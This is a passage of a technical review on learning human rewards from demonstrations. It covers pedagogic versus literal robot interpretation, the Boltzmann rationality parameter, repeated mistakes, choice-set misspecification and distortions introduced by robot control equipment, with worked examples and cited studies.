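| Coffee-lovers recorded | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, tea-lover | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, coffee-lover | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, coffee-lover | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the recorded actions when the tastes are known. This is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, or about 0.0033, for model 1 and $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$, or about 0.0008, for model 2. Model 1 therefore predicts the recorded actions better, with four times the likelihood of model 2.

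The inferential likelihood is the probability that a learner using the model gives to the correct tastes after seeing the actions. Both models identify everyone who goes left or right with certainty, so only the three people who wait matter. Starting from even odds, model 1 gives each of them a probability of 1/2 of preferring either drink, which makes its inferential likelihood $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model 2 gives a probability of 1/3 to tea and 2/3 to coffee. One of the three prefers tea and two prefer coffee, so its score is $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, or about 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inferring tastes. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which is a slip and would reverse the result.)

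Bayes' theorem shows where the two kinds of accuracy part. For any model $m$, with $x$ the action and $\theta$ the taste,

$$\log m(x \mid \theta) = \log m(\theta \mid x) + \log m(x) - \log p(\theta)$$

The last term is the same for every model, so a model can predict well either because it infers tastes well or because $m(x)$ is high, meaning that it predicts which actions are common whatever the taste. Only the first helps a reward learner. A model of teachers could score highly by predicting how often people loop while being slightly wrong about which colours they loop over.

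Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly and loses in this example only because the learner starts from even odds when two-thirds of the people prefer coffee. If the learner started from the true proportions, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128. In the tile experiment, each person demonstrated all eight reward functions, so the robot's even odds were correct, and the pedagogic robot's trouble must have come from its model of people.

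### The case for expecting teaching

If people do teach, a robot that interprets their actions literally misses information. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants soup while a robot helper believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its belief. A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

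Fisac and colleagues used simulated people and four possible recipes to compare a literal robot helping a literal person with a pedagogic robot helping a teacher. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right meal.

| Rationality parameter of the person | Literal pair | Pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

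Every robot in this comparison had the right model of its partner, so the results show that the gains are large when the assumption of teaching is correct. Milli and Dragan's objection is about what happens when that assumption is wrong. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it possible to solve larger games of this kind and found that the simulated person would deliberately choose worse actions because they were better signals.

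The most direct reply to Milli and Dragan is recent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, accept that pedagogic robots may be more sensitive to a wrong model, but argue that they give people more control. Their reasoning applies to the grass example too. If the robot's starting belief that grass is forbidden is $b$, then seeing a literal person on the pavement raises it to

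$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

and no further, however rational the person is. If $b$ is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot still acts as if grass were allowed. A second walk on the pavement would add more evidence, but in their game the robot acts straight after the person's first informative move.

In that game, the two partners each add one block to a stack. Structure A needs both blocks at the side, and structure B needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants A can only place a block at the side, which is also a good move for B. If the literal robot initially gives A a probability below 1/3, it builds B whatever the person does. The pedagogic robot assumes that a person who wanted B would have signalled it by building upwards, so it interprets a side block as a sign of A. A person who knows how the robot interprets each move can get either structure.

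The benefit depends on whether the person uses the signal. Suppose the robot gives A a 20% chance, and people want A 20% of the time. If the person knows the signals, the pedagogic robot always builds the right structure, and the literal robot builds it 80% of the time. A literal person who wants B places the first block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds towards A. The pedagogic robot therefore succeeds with literal people 60% of the time, while the literal robot still succeeds 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in simulation, so it is unknown how often real people would discover the signals.

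People and robots could agree on signals in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that the human and the assistant learn faster if they share a code from the start that links sequences of human actions to what the assistant should do. Milli and Dragan instead favour keeping the robot simple and making it easier for people to teach. The guidance Sun and colleagues gave novices is a step in that direction.

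A learner could also start by assuming that the demonstrator is teaching and drop that assumption if the evidence goes against it. Research on language suggests that learners don't always adjust in this way. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had AI models follow incomplete instructions from two speakers, one who expected them to use the context and one who meant the words literally. When feedback suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong, Claude still chose it 92.4% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%. Some people also keep choosing the contextual reading but become less confident in it.

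### Whether strange environments encourage teaching

None of these experiments compared familiar environments with unfamiliar ones. The workers in the coloured-tile study had practised on similar grids and knew exactly which colours were safe. It is therefore untested whether people teach more when a learner puts them in an unfamiliar environment.

Demonstrators may teach instead of acting naturally in an environment designed for reward learning. A maze built to separate two goals contains a choice that obviously matters, and the person may guess that the choice is a test. The maze also offers more chances to send a clear signal than an ordinary corridor does. But a teacher has to predict what the observer will conclude as well as plan a route, and someone who is struggling to find any route may have no attention left for this.

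Teaching could also become less effective in a strange place, because the robot may not perceive it as the person does. In a cooperative game, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that such a mismatch harmed teaching by demonstration less than teaching by language, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A learner might also not recognise some of a teacher's habits as teaching. According to *Teaching is a Process* (2026), people sometimes hold back on purpose, to let a robot become more independent or to test what it has learned. An IRL program would treat holding back as a choice made to gain reward.

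An experiment could give people the same known reward in a familiar and an unfamiliar grid, and tell only half of them that a program would learn from their moves. It would measure how much being told about the program changes behaviour in each grid. If the change were larger in the unfamiliar grid, unfamiliar environments would be making people more likely to teach. Comparing detours between the two grids wouldn't be enough, because people also take detours when they are lost or exploring. The pay would have to be the same for everyone, unlike in the experiments of Ho and colleagues.

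## When demonstrations become noisier

A person who understands a new environment, plans well in it and isn't trying to teach may still choose less consistently there than in a familiar one. In the Boltzmann formula, this means a lower rationality parameter $\beta$. The learning algorithm needs the right value of $\beta$, which may change from one environment to the next.

### Why consistency and stakes look alike

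When two options differ in value by $\Delta$ and the person picks the better one with probability $p$, the formula reduces to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\Delta$$

By counting choices, the learner can estimate only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward, not either one separately. If someone picks the better option 73% of the time, the product is 1. That could mean a $\beta$ of 1 and a difference of 1, or a $\beta$ of 0.25 and a difference of 4.

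Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same problem in two-player games, where a careful player with little to gain behaves just like a careless one with a lot to gain. They solve it by fixing the overall size of the reward parameters in advance. If they fix the wrong size, every parameter is off by the same factor, but the relative sizes are still right. Knowing $\beta$ would also solve the problem, since *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known $\beta$ determines the scale of the reward. The behaviour still doesn't determine whether the reward is disguised in the way it was at square 4 of the corridor, or how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes.

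A single wrong $\beta$ is fairly harmless if it applies to every demonstration, because multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change which option is best. A $\beta$ that differs between environments is more harmful.

### The same percentage in two kitchens

Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee in their own kitchen. In an unfamiliar kitchen, they steer a robot carrying a tray and choose between a route that keeps the floor dry and one that spills water on it.

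| | Familiar kitchen | Unfamiliar kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Better option | Tea | Dry floor |
| How often the person picks it | 73% | 73% |
| Real $\beta$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Real difference in value | 1 | 4 |
| Difference inferred with $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

The learner infers that a dry floor matters no more to this person than getting tea instead of coffee. If a robot can either bring coffee safely or bring tea with some risk of a spill, the person would accept a risk of up to 25%, but a robot using the inferred rewards would accept any risk short of certainty. Assuming the same lower $\beta$ in both kitchens doesn't help. At 0.25, for example, the learner infers a difference of 4 in each, so a dry floor and getting tea still look equally important.

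One solution is to offer the choice between tea and coffee in the unfamiliar kitchen too. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, the person would pick tea only 56% of the time. If their taste in drinks is the same in both places, the learner can infer that $\beta$ has fallen to a quarter of its old value.

Measuring this takes a lot of data, however. After 100 choices, the estimate of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.2. Using options known to differ by 4 would reduce the error to about 0.06, but the person would still be getting used to the strange kitchen while making those 100 choices.

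### What changes people's consistency

A choice can be hard because the options are nearly equal in value, in which case the formula predicts more mistakes even if $\beta$ stays the same. It can also be hard because the person struggles to evaluate the options, which lowers $\beta$. Both could have contributed to the result in the consumer research by Louviere and colleagues, where answers became less consistent as the designs became more efficient.

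*Noise in Cognition* distinguishes noise in people's estimates of each option from lapses, which are responses they didn't intend. Lapses don't fit the Boltzmann formula, because they happen even when one option is far better. If someone lapses on one choice in ten, and picks at random between two options when they do, they will choose the better one at most 95% of the time. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 will never infer a reward difference above 2.9 from those choices, even if the real difference is 50. If people lapse more in strange environments, the learner will underestimate their strongest preferences the most.

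The evidence on practice in these sources is mostly theoretical. *A Computational Analysis of the Effect of Hard Choices* reports that recent theories expect decision noise to fall as people gain experience with a task. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* includes a model in which $\beta$ changes with the number of trials $t$:

$$\beta_t = \theta\left(\frac{t}{10}\right)^c$$

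If $c$ is 0.5, $\beta$ doubles between the 10th trial and the 40th. A learner that moves a person to a new maze after two demonstrations would collect data from only the start of that curve.

Time pressure and tiredness can change what people choose as well as how consistently they choose it. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, participants chose the safe option more often as time pressure increased. They also drifted towards their most frequent choice as the experiment went on. A learner that only lowered $\beta$ for hurried people would still conclude that they liked safety more than they do. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) compared people who had done 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with others who had watched relaxing videos, and found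 that fatigue made both preferences and strategies less stable.

Consistency also depends on how predictable the environment is. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people facing more unexpected uncertainty chose more randomly but learned the options' values more precisely. A single $\beta$ fitted to their choices would combine these opposite changes.

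None of these experiments changed how well people knew an environment while keeping the difficulty of their choices the same. The closest is *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, where people chose between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later, in a laboratory and in two virtual settings. They were more consistent in the neutral virtual setting than in the laboratory, and the evidence favoured a higher $\beta$ there by about 100 to 1. Consistency did not clearly differ between the laboratory and the virtual gambling setting, and people's willingness to wait hardly changed.

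Unfamiliar surroundings alone therefore don't always make people less consistent. But participants faced the same choices in every setting and didn't have to plan a route or work out what their actions did, so the result is weak evidence about how consistent people would be in a maze with new rules.

### Estimating beta from known rewards

The most direct way to measure $\beta$ is to assign people a reward function and see how well they pursue it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, where a person decides when to halt a robot. For each type, they picked the value that made the person's choices $c_i$ most likely under the known reward $r'$:

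$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid r', \beta)$$

They first tested this on simulated people in a grid of 100 squares in four colours. Each simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions, then five times on an unknown one. The feedback on the known functions was enough to estimate $\beta$ accurately. When people were very inconsistent, the fitted value led to much better reward inference than the usual default of 1. When people were more consistent than a $\beta$ of 1 implies, using the default did little harm.

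Ghosal and colleagues explain why overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best explanations of their behaviour whatever value $\hat\beta$ the learner assumes for $\beta$. But if they make a mistake that lowers their reward by $\Delta$, the probability of that mistake under the true reward is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$, which shrinks quickly as $\hat\beta$ grows.

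In the five-square corridor, someone with a $\beta$ of 0.25 steps away from their favourite drink 38% of the time. After one step, a learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 assigns 99.995% probability to the preference it infers, but that inference is wrong 38% of the time. A learner that assumes the correct $\beta$ assigns only 62% probability to the same inference.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they tried every combination of four real and assumed values of $\beta$. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when the assumed $\beta$ was lower than the real one. With more demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, though a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate. However, when Ghosal and colleagues checked the inferred reward values instead of the behaviour they led to,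 a default $\beta$ that was too low did worse than the fitted value.

The simulations also included people with systematic biases. Fitting $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments of an experience. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, on a scale where 0 matches the best policy and 1 matches random behaviour. Fitting $\beta$ did not help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. That is a false belief about the dynamics, so fitting $\beta$ may also fail to help when people misjudge what their actions do in a new environment.

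Seven people then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions on the same kind of grid. To make demonstrating difficult, the researchers ran the game at six steps a second and had the marker keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. They fitted $\beta$ to the data from four of the reward functions and tried to infer the fifth, repeating this for each of the five.

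| What the learner used | Did fitting beat the default? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever type it expected to tell it more | Yes | 0.0001 |

The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were consistent, but less informative when they were not. A learner that overestimates $\beta$ for demonstrations will therefore request too many demonstrations.

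This study varied how difficult the task was, not how familiar participants were with it. Participants could practise as much as they wanted beforehand, and the sliding marker would have been awkward even for an expert. They also gave all their demonstrations before comparing any paths, so they had more experience of the grid when they made the comparisons. The method assumes that people can pursue an assigned reward as they would their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in some settings.

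### Letting beta vary

Fitting one $\beta$ to each type of feedback still assumes that every demonstration is equally reliable. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaced the constant with a function of the state, so that a person can be careful in one part of an environment and careless in another. But this flexibility brings back the original ambiguity, because if $\beta$ can take any value in each kitchen, any ratio between the value of tea and the value of a dry floor can fit the 73% in both.

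Several methods use extra information to limit that freedom. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot directs a person's attention to certain features of two paths before asking which they prefer. It then assumes a separate $\beta$ for each feature in each question. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to demonstrations, with separate $\beta$ values before and after an explanation.

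Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary $\beta$ when training language models on people's comparisons between answers. Another language model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The method then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls once $D$ passes it. In the main test, simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed $\beta$ gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, while the variable $\beta$ raised this to 67.6%. The original model, before this training, scored 42.4%.

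This worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected most reliably, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The test questions also had correct answers, whereas a judge of demonstrations would have to tell a mistaken detour from a deliberate one without knowing what the person wanted. If it mistook deliberate detours for errors, it would discount unusual preferences.

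*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps $\beta$ fixed but allows for people who are still learning what they like. It assumes that their reward estimates improve, so that the average error eventually approaches zero. The paper notes that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to choose the best option and is not itself a model of learning.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not use $\beta$. Someone sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If the limit in the familiar kitchen is 0.3, tea could be better than coffee by up to 1.1, or coffee better than tea by up to 0.4. The method avoids false precision, but setting the limit requires knowing how badly people perform in an environment they may never have seen.

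### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as independent of the others, whatever the value of $\beta$. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people the same decision twice. Someone who independently picks the better option 73% of the time will give different answers on 39% of the pairs, while someone following a fixed rule will always repeat their answer.

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* used repeated games in this way. People often changed their choices when a game was repeated, so some of the noise was random, but the analysis also found a deterministic part that would recur in the same situation. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* similarly warns that high fitted noise can mean people are using a simple rule that the model leaves out.

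Laidlaw and Dragan, whose commuter kept taking the same slower route, propose a model for such people. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, a person picks a whole policy $\pi$ and then acts on it, with probability

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,J(\pi)\right)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward the policy is expected to earn. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each action now helps predict the next. After watching someone walk around the right side of an obstacle, the model expects them to go right again.

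There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. The training favoured policies that earned high rewards and differed from one another. They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing, even though it used the correct reward. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on other people's games, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

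The difference could be very large for reward learning. Suppose a coffee-lover turns left in the corridor out of habit, towards the tea, on ten trips in a row. With a $\beta$ of 1, the standard learner multiplies the odds in favour of tea by $e^2$ after each trip, reaching about 485 million to one. A simplified model could instead assume that the person picks a direction once, according to the value of a single trip, and then sticks to it. All ten trips then count as one choice, and the odds are only about 7 to 1.

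Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this for future work. They note that it may perform poorly if a person is very far from optimal. A newcomer is more likely to be that far off, and may not have settled into any policy yet.

### When similar routes distort the choice

People can also appear inconsistent because the learner counts nearly identical options separately. Suppose two equally good routes lead around an obstacle, one on each side. A Boltzmann model over whole routes gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there, reduces the probability of going left to 25%.

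*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 80 people recruited online. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. In another group, which had three similar routes on the right, 41% did. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% for that group. The paper's own model, LESS, gives a route less weight the more other routes resemble it, and predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although the group had only 37 people.

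A Boltzmann learner with a $\beta$ of 1 would infer from the second group that the left route was worth 0.73 more than each route on the right. The first group's choices suggest that people liked it slightly less. A designer may therefore change the inferred reward just by opening a gap in a wall that adds similar routes.

The effect of the extra routes depends on the version of the model. If the learner scores one step at a time using ordinary values, the extra routes don't matter because there are only two options to compare at the start, left and right. In the variant with a bonus for random behaviour, having three equally good routes raises the value of going right.

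Correcting for similarity had mixed results on a real robot arm, which 12 people guided through three household tasks. The researchers repeated each inference with different samples of alternative paths to test how stable the answers were. With one demonstration and small samples, LESS was more stable than the Boltzmann model on two of the tasks. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more stable. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the Boltzmann model giving most weight to the few demonstrations that resembled no other path. They could not tell whether its answers were also more accurate.

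## Errors introduced by robot controls and recording equipment

Even when a demonstrator plans well and chooses consistently, a robot may record something they didn't intend. The person acts through a joystick, a headset or some other device, and the learner receives only what the device transmits. Some people misunderstand what the controls do, which is a false belief about the dynamics. Equipment also causes errors by people who understand it perfectly, because it makes some motions difficult or impossible.

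### From intention to recording

| Method | What the person does | What can distort the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | Moves the robot's arm by hand | The robot may store positions without the force behind them |
| Joystick or spacemouse | Pushes or twists a control that sets the robot's direction and speed | People often split one motion into separate moves and turns |
| Virtual-reality (VR) controller | Moves a tracked controller, and the robot's hand copies the motion | Large rotations require the person to stop and reset the controller |
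| Hand gestures | Moves a bare hand in front of a sensor | The sensor can lose track of the hand |
| Handheld or wearable recorder | Does the task with a handheld gripper or a body-worn camera, with no robot present | The robot may be unable to repeat the motion |

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, describe the equipment as a filter on the person's policy:

$$(s,a) \sim \phi_x\left(\pi_H(s),\,\rho\right)$$

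Here $\pi_H$ is the policy the person has in mind, $\rho$ is the dynamics, and $\phi_x$ is the change that control method $x$ makes before the robot records the state $s$ and action $a$. For example, joystick-style controls make it easy to move in straight lines, so recordings may contain more straight lines than the person intended. A learner that leaves out $\phi_x$ will attribute those lines to the person's reward.

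The formula doesn't specify what $\phi_x$ does. To find out, researchers can have the same person do the same task with different controls.

### One demonstrator, three sets of controls

Li and colleagues trained one person to use kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a spacemouse. The person practised equally with each and then recorded 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning over a glass, and pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set of demonstrations to imitate them, and tested each policy 20 times.

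Kinesthetic teaching produced the best policies for the drawer, by a large margin, and for the glass. It did worse with the sanitiser because the recording didn't capture how hard the person pressed the pump. The robot's motors don't drive the arm during kinesthetic teaching, so the robot stores a series of positions and later replays them to work out the commands. When it replayed the positions for the sanitiser, it failed to dispense anything. Li and colleagues replayed the motion again, correcting for the error in the first replay. This worked but made the recorded actions jerky.

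They also tried mixing kinesthetic and VR demonstrations for the drawer and the glass. The best mixed policies beat those trained on one method by 20% on average. For the glass, however, the success rate was 75%, compared with 70% for kinesthetic teaching alone, a difference of one trial in 20.

Using one demonstrator excludes differences between people from the comparison, but it can't show how much those differences matter. In a second study, 12 students, half of them experienced in training robots, used kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a spacemouse. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching before they felt ready (p = 0.038) and found it less frustrating. But most would have chosen a VR controller or spacemouse to collect a large dataset, because moving the robot arm by hand is tiring.

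### When novices teach a robot

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared kinesthetic teaching, a joystick and hand gestures. Eight people used each method to demonstrate two or three versions of each of three tasks on a board of small fittings, giving 168 demonstrations in total. The robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times, and the table shows how often it succeeded.

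| Method | Put a peg in a bowl | Touch a point with a probe | Wrap a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic | 88% | 83% | 58% |
| Joystick | 99% | 80% | 53% |
| Hand gestures | 93% | 72% | 49% |

The joystick worked best for the peg task, which mostly required moving straight down. The probe had to be at the right angle, which was awkward with separate controls for moving and turning. Cable wrapping took about 24 seconds by kinesthetic teaching but over a minute with the other methods.

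Most failures came from poor execution, such as a slipping grip, a misaligned probe or an incomplete loop of cable, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. But Vanc and colleagues had asked the participants to do the tasks with their own hand first and had given them practical guidelines, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would misunderstand a task in an unfamiliar environment.

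Some people also left out the final step of putting the object in the bowl. A reward learner could infer from this that they didn't care where the object ended up.

### What practice can and can't fix

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, an early large study of operator skill, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) sorted six remote operators into three pairs by ability. Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations of placing a square nut on a rod. Policies that copied the best pair succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 22% for the worst pair. With memory of earlier steps, the rates rose to 66% and 39%. On an easier task, moving a drinks can, memory narrowed the gap to 7 percentage points (99% and 92%).

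More recent work shows that the display matters as well as the controls. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and 4 experts steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. With a realistic image of the hand, which hid part of the scene, novices succeeded 53% of the time and experts 90%. Another group of novices, who saw only dots marking the hand's joints and fingertips, with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded 74% of the time. Each group had only six novices, and their results varied widely.

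The value of these demonstrations depended on what the robot could observe. Among the three novice groups, the highlighted-dot demonstrations produced the weakest policies when the robot used a depth camera (46%) and the strongest when it received the positions of the dots and two points on the mug (57%). Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that actions can seem consistent to the operator but erratic to a learner that lacks the operator's cues. An IRL program has the same problem if it assumes that the person could see everything in the recorded state.

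Practice improves skill but doesn't remove the equipment's own limits. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), nine surgeons and residents and seven novices moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. Over four trials, completion time with the robot fell by 27 seconds per trial and was still falling at the end. Measures that depended on the robot's maximum speed and joint range did not detectably change, although the study was too small to rule out a change.

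Companies that collect robot data on a large scale can rely on practice to reduce control errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that one centre's 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, which staff review and clean before training. Demonstrators in designed environments usually get far less practice, so their recordings may contain many more control errors than commercial datasets.

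### Recording without a robot

Other companies record demonstrations without a robot. Devadasan (2026), in *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots*, reports on people in India who earn money by filming their chores. They use their own hands in familiar places, which removes the problem of unfamiliar controls, but the camera can introduce other errors. Gao (2026), in the Chinese industry report *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场*, writes that the hands easily slip out of view of cheap head-mounted cameras. Collectors have to train wearers how to move their heads, so the equipment changes the behaviour being recorded.

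A robot may also be unable to do what the person did. In *ARMADA*, Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024) recorded 15 people doing three tasks with their bare hands and had a real robot replay the motions. Participants wore a headset that could show a virtual robot following their hands.

| Condition, in the order people did them | Successful replays |
|---|---|
| Virtual robot hidden | 1.3% |
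| Virtual robot visible | 71.1% |
| Virtual robot hidden again | 33.3% |

People had evidently learned something about the robot's limits, but could apply only part of it without the display. Some of the improvement may also have come from a change in instructions. The researchers first asked people to move naturally, then asked them to make the virtual robot do the task, even when they couldn't see the robot.

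*FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) attached a phone to a handheld gripper. Whenever the real robot would be unable to follow the person's motion, a virtual arm on the screen turned red and the phone vibrated. With this feedback, successful replays rose from 8 to 10 out of 10 for putting a block in a bin, and from 2 to 6 for tossing it in. The remaining failures came from the flick of the wrist that releases the block, which was too brief for the person to correct.

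Without the warnings, demonstrations of the placing task exceeded at least one of the robot's limits in 83% of moments, yet 8 of the 10 replays succeeded. A recording that exceeds the limits can therefore still be a useful demonstration of the task.

Some researchers remove such recordings anyway. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026), a project that trains robots on handheld-gripper recordings, discards a whole demonstration if the robot can't reliably carry out the motion. Other recordings fail earlier, when software tries to reconstruct the gripper's path. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than 60% of recordings from the original version of a popular handheld gripper survived processing.

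### Bad examples and wrong rewards

Nearly all of these studies measured whether a robot could replay a demonstration or learn to copy it, which doesn't show whether a learner would infer the right reward. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, note that novices often complete a task with jerky movements, repeated corrections or joints near their limits, and that such demonstrations can be poor training data. But these demonstrations may still make the person's goal clear.

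Suppose a person wants a robot to carry coffee across a desk without passing over a laptop. With kinesthetic teaching, their hand shakes and they stop twice, but they clearly go around the laptop. With a joystick, curves are so difficult that they move in a straight line over it every time. The joystick demonstrations are easier to copy because they are smooth, short and nearly identical, but the learner wrongly infers from them that the person doesn't mind having coffee above the laptop. The shaky demonstrations support the right reward.

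Some equipment errors affect both kinds of learning in similar ways. In the sanitiser task, the missing force made the demonstration hard to copy, and it could also lead a reward learner to infer that the person only wanted to touch the pump. In general, an equipment error distorts the learned reward if it changes something the reward might depend on, such as the distance from the laptop. Shaking can affect a learner that infers whether the person likes smooth motion, but not one that considers only the destination.

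Cleaning the data can make the inferred reward worse. If a researcher discards every toss that is too fast for the robot, only the slow ones remain, and the learner may conclude that the person prefers to throw slowly. Live warnings could have the same effect, because people slow down to stop the phone vibrating.

### When an impossible motion looks like a rejected one

The straight line over the laptop misleads the learner because it believes that the person could have gone around. The behaviours a person could have produced are their choice set, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study as a source of error in its own right. For a demonstration $\xi$ from a choice set $C$, the Boltzmann model gives

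$$P(\xi \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}$$

The sum covers everything the person could have done. If the learner includes a motion that the equipment makes impossible, it treats that motion as an option the person rejected.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose their only other option is to spill all of it. The learner assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person wants to keep the coffee in the cup and that the person wants to spill it. Each quarter of a cup spilled is worth −1 under the first hypothesis and +1 under the second, and $\beta$ is 1.

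With the correct choice set, the probability of spilling 75% is $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-4})$, or 0.73, for someone who wants to keep the coffee and 0.27 for someone who wants to spill it. The learner's belief that the person wants to keep the coffee therefore rises to 73%.

Now suppose the learner assumes the person could have spilled any number of quarters of the coffee, including none. Under this assumption, someone who wanted to keep the coffee would spill 75% with probability 0.03, compared with 0.23 for someone who wanted to spill it. The probability the learner assigns to the person wanting to keep the coffee falls to 12%. The table also shows the result if the person spills 75% five times in a row.

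| Amounts the learner thinks the person could have spilled | Belief in "keep the coffee" after one demonstration | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 73% | 99% |
| 50%, 75% or 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% | 0.005% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

A learner that slightly overestimates the person's abilities becomes unsure, and one that overestimates them more becomes confidently wrong. A learner gets no information from an action if it thinks the person had no alternative.

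### Which choice-set error does less harm

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the same pattern holds more generally for a person who always picks the best option available. If the learner leaves out some of the person's options, the demonstration is still the best of the rest, so the learner never rules out the true reward, though at worst it learns nothing. If the learner adds options the person doesn't have, one of them may be better than the demonstration under the true reward, and the learner can become certain of a wrong reward. They therefore recommend underestimating what people can do.

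Freedman and colleagues suggest instead that the learner should assume a large choice set. They gave simulated people and learners random sets of routes through grid worlds and measured how much reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the true set. A negative loss means that the learner did better by assuming the wrong set.

| Learner's mistake | Could the person produce the best option in either set? | Average loss |
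|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
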